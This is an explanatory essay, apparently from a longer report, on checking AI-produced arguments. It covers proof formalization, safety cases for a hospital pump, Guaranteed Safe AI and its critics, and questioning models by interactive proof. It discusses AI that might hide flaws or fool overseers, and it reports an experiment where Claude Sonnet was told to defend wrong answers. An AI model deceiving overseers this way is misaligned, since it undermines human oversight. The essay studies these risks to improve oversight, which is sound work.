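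Correlated errors sometimes let more sound proofs pass. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects every step in 1 percent of sound proofs, perhaps because it misreads their notation, and makes no false alarms in the rest. Its average false-alarm rate per step is still 1 percent, but 99 percent of sound proofs now pass. The figure of 4 in 100,000 therefore underestimates how many sound proofs pass when a checker's false alarms are concentrated in a few of them.

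Checking is usually less reliable when misses are correlated. Two independent checkers that each miss 2 percent of flaws would both miss the same flaw 4 times in 10,000. If they share the same blind spots, together they still miss 2 percent. Similarly, suppose an author makes the same mistake in five steps and a checker misses that kind of mistake 20 percent of the time. If the misses are independent, all five mistakes would get through about 3 times in 10,000. If the checker catches either all five or none, they could all get through 20 percent of the time. An overseer therefore needs to measure how often checkers fail together as well as how often each one fails.

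### Costs that length does not show

Someone also has to extract the small steps and their premises, which can introduce or hide errors. For example, FaithSieve's rewriting did not always preserve a proof's first error.

Splitting the work can also deprive agents of context. Gloeckle and colleagues first had one agent write all the definitions and theorem statements in a short paper, then assigned each theorem to a separate agent. This worked for simple papers and single book chapters but did not scale, because the agents could not handle enough context. For the textbook, the researchers gave the agents a shared code base, a list of open problems and reviewers for every change. Coordination then became a problem. Finished work waited in a long queue to be merged into the shared code, and some of it was no longer compatible by the time its turn came.

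Smaller steps may also make it harder for readers to follow the overall argument. In *Formally Verified AI Co-Reasoning*, Mehta, Lu and colleagues studied LeanTutor, a system that translates students' proofs into Lean and returns feedback in ordinary language. They translated the Lean steps of 100 proofs back into prose and used a model to judge whether each step matched one the student had written. The match rate was 79 percent for whole lemmas, 41 percent for the smaller claims inside them, and 10 percent for tactic states, the intermediate goals that Lean shows as a proof proceeds. Someone checking the proof by its tactic states would therefore mostly be reading statements the student didn't write.

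Tactic states, the finest level, also covered only 41 percent of the steps the students did write, compared with 72 percent for lemmas and 76 percent for the smaller claims. An intermediate step size may be better than the smallest one if the overseer wants to know whether the original argument is valid.

A formal checker can also hide missing steps by filling them in. A student who jumps to a true conclusion may get full credit because the system finds the missing argument itself. To prevent this, Mehta and colleagues had LeanTutor withhold credit when the Lean proof of one claim covered two or more items in the marking scheme. On 50 answers to one problem, LeanTutor's agreement with human graders rose from 57.1 to only 62.1 percent.

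Anyone who doesn't want to rely on somebody else's check needs the computing power to repeat it. Buzzard reports that the Fermat proof took nearly 20 times as long to compile as the whole of Mathlib, even on a powerful machine lent by Anthropic. A small, simple kernel makes the result easier to trust, but checking a proof of this size still takes a lot of computing power.

### Who pays now

At Wiedijk's 2003 rate of one working week per page, formalizing Armstrong's 145-page paper would have taken one person almost three years. AI agents did it in about 36 hours, or 15 minutes per page.

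The price has fallen too, though the published figures are hard to compare. Gloeckle and colleagues spent about $100,000 on their textbook in early 2026, or $200 per page. They estimated that this was no more than the salaries of a human team. In October, Armstrong recommended a $200 subscription to Claude or ChatGPT, and ideally both. One month of both would cost less than $3 per page of his paper, but he has several subscriptions and runs the agents on a server with many processors. Subscription prices may also differ from what the computing costs the AI companies.

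In Armstrong's method, a cheap model does most of the writing and gets about 80 percent of it right, and stronger models repair the rest. This works because Lean rejects invalid proofs, whichever model wrote them. Agents write the most important statements first and then freeze them, much as Prove2Me does.

The human author now spends much less time writing proofs, but still has to read the statements. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes making this change with little programming experience. He took a Lean course in autumn 2025 and thinks he was probably the worst student in the class. In February 2026, his collaborator Jaume de Dios Pont suggested formalizing their papers with AI, and within a month they had two in Lean. Taylor found that about 10 hours of classes were enough for him to check confidently that his papers had been formalized correctly.

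In February, the process was difficult and the code was very poor. By November, Taylor was offering instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model could follow, and more than a dozen people in his research community had verified their papers. He also uses Lean while he is working on a paper. A long paper on differential equations may have five or six largely separate parts that must fit together at the end, and once Lean has confirmed one part, he feels free to take more risks with the others.

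The guide that Taylor wrote with Liehr and Muñoz-Lahoz gives prompts for papers under 150 pages that need nothing beyond Mathlib. It also describes a game for learning to read formal statements, in which a model writes two Lean versions of a theorem, one with a subtle mistake, and players try to pick the faithful one. Overseers could practise the same way, and their scores would roughly measure how often they miss a mistranslation.

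Authors have an advantage here because they know what they meant. *PaperFormalizer* (Blanchet, 2026) presents a system that uses this knowledge. It stops to ask a paper's author whenever a statement has more than one reading, and the author decides on any repair that might change what the paper claims. If the author were an untrusted AI, an overseer could not safely leave those decisions to it.

In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, Traytel (2026) describes a position closer to an overseer's. He asked Claude to formalize a result in financial mathematics that his second cousin had proved with two colleagues, though he calls himself "quite clueless" about the subject. Three weeks later, he had a complete proof of more than 100,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle, having contributed little more than encouragement and occasional suggestions. His cousin can judge whether the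 formal theorem matches the one in the paper, but a new result from an AI may have no human author who can make that check.

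## Carrying the method beyond mathematics

Step-by-step checking works in mathematics partly because mathematics has four properties. Statements are exact, so readers who know the definitions agree on what a step claims. The rules of inference are fixed, so a kernel can apply them without judgement. Premises are axioms and earlier theorems, which stay true whatever happens in the outside world. The conclusion depends only on the steps, so once they pass, nobody needs to check anything else. Most arguments that an overseer of AI has to judge lack at least one of these properties.

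### A safety argument for a hospital pump

Suppose an AI writes new control software for a hospital pump that feeds a painkiller into a patient's vein, and argues that the software is safe to deploy. A structured version of the argument might go as follows.

1. Whatever the input, the software never orders more than the hourly limit that the doctor entered.
2. The pumps on the ward run exactly this software.
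3. The motor delivers the amount the software orders, to within 5 percent.
4. The limits that doctors enter are safe for their patients, even with 5 percent more.
5. The software cannot harm a patient in any other way.
6. By steps 1 to 5, the software is safe to deploy.

| Step | Who could check it | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A proof assistant | A wrong definition of "hour" |
| 2 | A program, by comparing digital fingerprints | Altered hardware |
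| 3 | Engineers, by measuring pumps | Wear, or a bad batch |
| 4 | Doctors, from trials and experience | An unusual patient |
| 5 | Nobody completely | A danger that nobody thought of |
| 6 | A program, once the terms are exact | Nothing, if the terms are right |

Step 1 is well suited to a proof assistant, but somebody still has to read the formal statement. If that statement limits the dose in each clock hour rather than in any 60-minute period, the pump could deliver a full hour's dose at 9:55 and another at 10:05 without breaking the limit.

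Step 5 is the hardest. In a proof by cases, the author can prove that the cases cover every number, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a pump can harm someone. For example, the new software might sound so many needless alarms that nurses start to ignore them. An overseer who refused every step they could not confirm would have to refuse step 5 for any pump.

*Recursive Oversight Decomposition* proposes that overseers look for such gaps in AI-generated science by checking the evidence for a claim against explicit criteria for completeness. They would use several decompositions to reduce the bias of any one model. The proposed experiments have not yet been run.

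### Reducing oversight to a specification

Miranda is more optimistic about formal methods outside mathematics. He suspects that most of what people care about, even love, has a structure that some formal language could express. People would then need to understand only the statement, definitions and assumptions. Amazon's cloud business already uses Lean to verify Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what.

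Cedar is a favourable case because the rules and the requests they govern are both inside a computer. Steps 3 to 5 of the pump argument are assumptions about motors, patients and nurses. Writing them in Lean would not make them true, but it would at least show the hospital which questions to ask engineers and which to ask doctors.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose bringing such assumptions into the proof. Their approach has three components:

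- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or a limit on the probability that it does not.

For the pump, the world model would cover the motor, the drug and the patient's breathing. The specification might limit the chance that the patient's breathing becomes dangerously slow.

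Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs because tests can miss rare failures. Evaluators spent months testing ChatGPT, for example, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The world model can leave some predictions inexact. It can allow for a range of things a nurse might do, as long as the verifier shows that the specification holds for all of them.

The guarantee can also take account of errors in the model. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If the AI provably meets the specification in the model for n steps, it should meet it in the real world with probability at least

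(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For a controller that acts once a second, with ε at one in a million, the formula gives 99.6 percent over an hour, 92 percent over a day and 7 percent over 30 days. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI for a limited time and shutting it down unless it passes verification again. Under this formula, renewing the proof every hour helps only if new measurements also correct the model.

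One objection is that the world is too complex to model. Proponents reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs makes those assumptions explicit. They also argue that if an AI can plan reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This second reply is weaker, because the AI's own model might be far too complicated for people to audit.

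### The gap between the model and the world

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols, not to the machines and people those symbols represent. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The verification ruled out certain bugs, but not a faulty transistor or a bad landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20 percent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from 50 to about 40 percent.

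Dickson's main example is a DNA synthesis machine with a proof that it cannot make anything harmful. He thinks such a proof would require simulating years of a virus's activity in a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A commenter objected that the original proposal was only for a machine that provably cannot make certain specified pathogens. That is easier to specify, but it offers no protection against other pathogens.

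Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be cautious instead of precise. She argues that one could show a virus cannot infect people by checking that none of its proteins could get it through the outer membrane of a human cell. This check would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but it would not require simulating a body. She acknowledges that the method is still beyond current capabilities. It also covers only one kind of harm; Dickson mentions another, inserting a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

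Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann proposes tying the proof to the machine cryptographically, which works only if people can trust the hardware. For errors in the world model, she recommends a monitor that compares predictions with what happens and hands control to a simpler, more cautious system when they diverge. The pump could fall back to a low fixed dose, though some machines have no safe fallback.

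Ammann recommends the approach for well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains, but considers it unpromising for chatbots because natural language is too open-ended. She also presents it as a way to contain AI systems that might be able to exploit human psychology. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could build a cautious but sound model of human psychology. If nobody can, the approach would have to keep people from dealing directly with such systems.

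Dalrymple led a programme based on these ideas at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In November, ARIA (2025) announced a new focus on verified software for critical infrastructure. It cancelled the part of the programme meant to develop a general-purpose workflow, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. One reason was that feedback comes faster in information technology, so the change does not show that the original plan was impossible. The new focus moves the work towards problems in which more of the premises concern what happens inside a computer.

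Zac Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports AI-written verified software in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, but says it is no substitute for work on AI safety. Secure software would make it harder for a dangerous AI to break into a power station, but it would not stop operators who trust the AI from following its bad advice.

*Speedrunning 4 mistakes you make when your alignment*, a post by someone with four years' experience of proof assistants, argues that the gap between the world and the specification does more harm than the gap between the specification and the code. The author also doubts that people can write down the properties they care about in any practical specification language. A commenter who works on software for self-driving cars agreed that nobody could prove a competitive neural network safe, but said it would be useful to prove things about the code around it, such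 as that a module always finishes on time or that a faster version gives the same outputs as the original. For the network itself, the commenter would measure the conditions in which it is reliable and shut the machine down outside them.

### Harm that no single step reveals

Even a perfect check of every step may not be enough. Suppose a company publishes the average salary of its 20 employees, which is £50,000. One person leaves, nobody else's pay changes, and the company publishes a new average of £49,000 for the remaining 19. A checker who sees one figure at a time would approve both, because neither reveals anyone's salary on its own. But together they show that the person who left earned 20 × 50,000 − 19 × 49,000 = £69,000.

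The pump argument has the same weakness. Two pumps could each stay within a safe limit while giving the same patient different drugs that both slow breathing. A combination of harmless actions can be harmful, unlike a logical argument, which is valid if every step is valid. A program could check for either problem if somebody had thought to specify it.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), makes a similar point about neural networks. No single neuron can be deceptive, so someone who examined a deceptive network one neuron at a time would find nothing wrong. The pieces must therefore be unable to work together towards a bad outcome, as well as being simple. One way to ensure this is to require them to be independent of each other. ARC hopes to estimate from a model's internal structure how often it would behave catastrophically, without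 waiting for examples, but much of that method does not exist yet.

The same account explains when an overseer can rely on samples. Training may have shaped a model to fool people, so it may behave differently on cases they have not tested. Nature has not been trained this way, so measuring a random sample of the pump's motors gives reasonable evidence about the rest. A few successful test runs give much weaker evidence about the pump's software if it was written by an AI that might have hidden a flaw.

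### Dividing a proof among a thousand readers

The post on proof-based strategies imagines an alien sending a one-gigabyte file that proves the Riemann hypothesis in Rocq. Its author would treat a successful check as evidence for the theorem but would not feel obliged to believe it. That seems too cautious for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had already vetted its formal statement when the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the Lean proof released in November 2026. By contrast, nobody has a vetted formal statement of the claim that an AI is safe.

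In the comments, the author passed on a friend's suggestion to divide a million lines of proof into 1,000 segments and give each to an expert. The author guessed, without any measurement, that this would give two or three times as much assurance as trusting the software alone. The experts would mostly repeat work that the kernel does better. A person might notice that a definition does not match its name, but the definition may be in one segment and the theorem that depends on it in another.

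If each reader took one segment, nobody would see a problem that appears only when two segments are read together. There are 499,500 pairs of segments. If each reader took two segments, they would cover at most 1,000 pairs, or 0.2 percent. To cover every pair, each reader would have to read at least 33 segments, or 33,000 lines, even if almost no pair were read twice. A flaw spread over three segments would be even harder to catch.

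The readers would be more useful if they all studied the theorem's statement and the definitions behind it. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on 5,600 lines, so a thousand people reading 1,000 lines each could together read every line about 180 times. Each person could follow a definition through all the others it uses. Dividing the text among readers makes more sense where no kernel has checked the steps, as in an ordinary safety argument, but some readers would have to look only at how the parts interact.

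### Questioning a model about its answer

An overseer can also question the model that produced an argument. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* works out when this gives a person good grounds to accept an answer without knowing how the model reached it. The checks have to test the claim itself, and the method needs several conditions:

- The claim and the records it refers to stay fixed during the conversation.
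- Each check that counts has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model replies.
- The person can carry out the checks reliably in the time available.
- The person decides in advance how much evidence is enough, and rejects the claim if any check fails.

Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check when the person makes no mistake, and let c be the lowest chance that the person makes none. The chance that a false claim passes n checks is then at most

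[1 − c(1 − q)]ⁿ.

If an honest model gives an adequate reply with probability at least a, a true claim passes all n checks with probability at least (ac)ⁿ. More checks therefore protect better against false claims but also create more chances to reject a true one.

In one example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer lists 100 requirements, such as that a certain speaker's two sessions do not overlap, and checks one at random in each round. If only one requirement is broken, each round has a 99 percent chance of missing it, even if the organizer makes no mistakes. If each check is guaranteed to be right only 90 percent of the time (c = 0.9), the organizer needs 332 passed checks to get the risk of accepting a bad schedule below 5 percent. But a correct schedule's guaranteed chance of passing all 332 is then close to zero. An organizer who made no mistakes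 could check each of the 100 requirements once instead.

The organizer can also follow up on suspicious replies, but the chance that those questions will expose a conflict is unknown. If only one check in five is chosen at random, the number of passed checks needed rises to 1,663.

The method works much better for checking the product of two matrices (grids of numbers). The person picks a random list of zeros and ones, multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by it, and compares the results instead of redoing the multiplication. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time, because even one wrong entry affects many of the possible tests. For two 20 × 20 matrices, five tests limit the risk of accepting a wrong product to 3.3 percent and accept a right one at least 91 percent of the time. Redoing the multiplication limits that risk only to 6.2 percent, because the calculation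 assumes that people make more mistakes on one large task. Redoing it would also meet the researchers' 5 percent target if the task were half as demanding as they assumed.

The pump argument is harder to check than the schedule because nobody has a complete list of dangers to sample at random. With the schedule, the organizer can at least write down every requirement before talking to the model.

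The researchers also had one model question another, though without the random checks their theory requires. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 198 difficult science questions. The answers Haiku accepted without change were right 93.5 percent of the time, compared with 51.1 percent for the rest. When Sonnet was told to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted 6 percent of these answers. The rate was 9 percent when Sonnet was also told that it was facing a smaller model, but that difference could be due to chance.

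On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32 percent of Sonnet's wrong initial answers and only 25 percent of its right ones. Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to question the answers properly. No people took part in these tests, so it is still unknown how reliably people would carry out the checks. The researchers propose measuring this by comparing people who review a whole argument at once with people who check small parts of it, with and without the chance to ask the model for more evidence.
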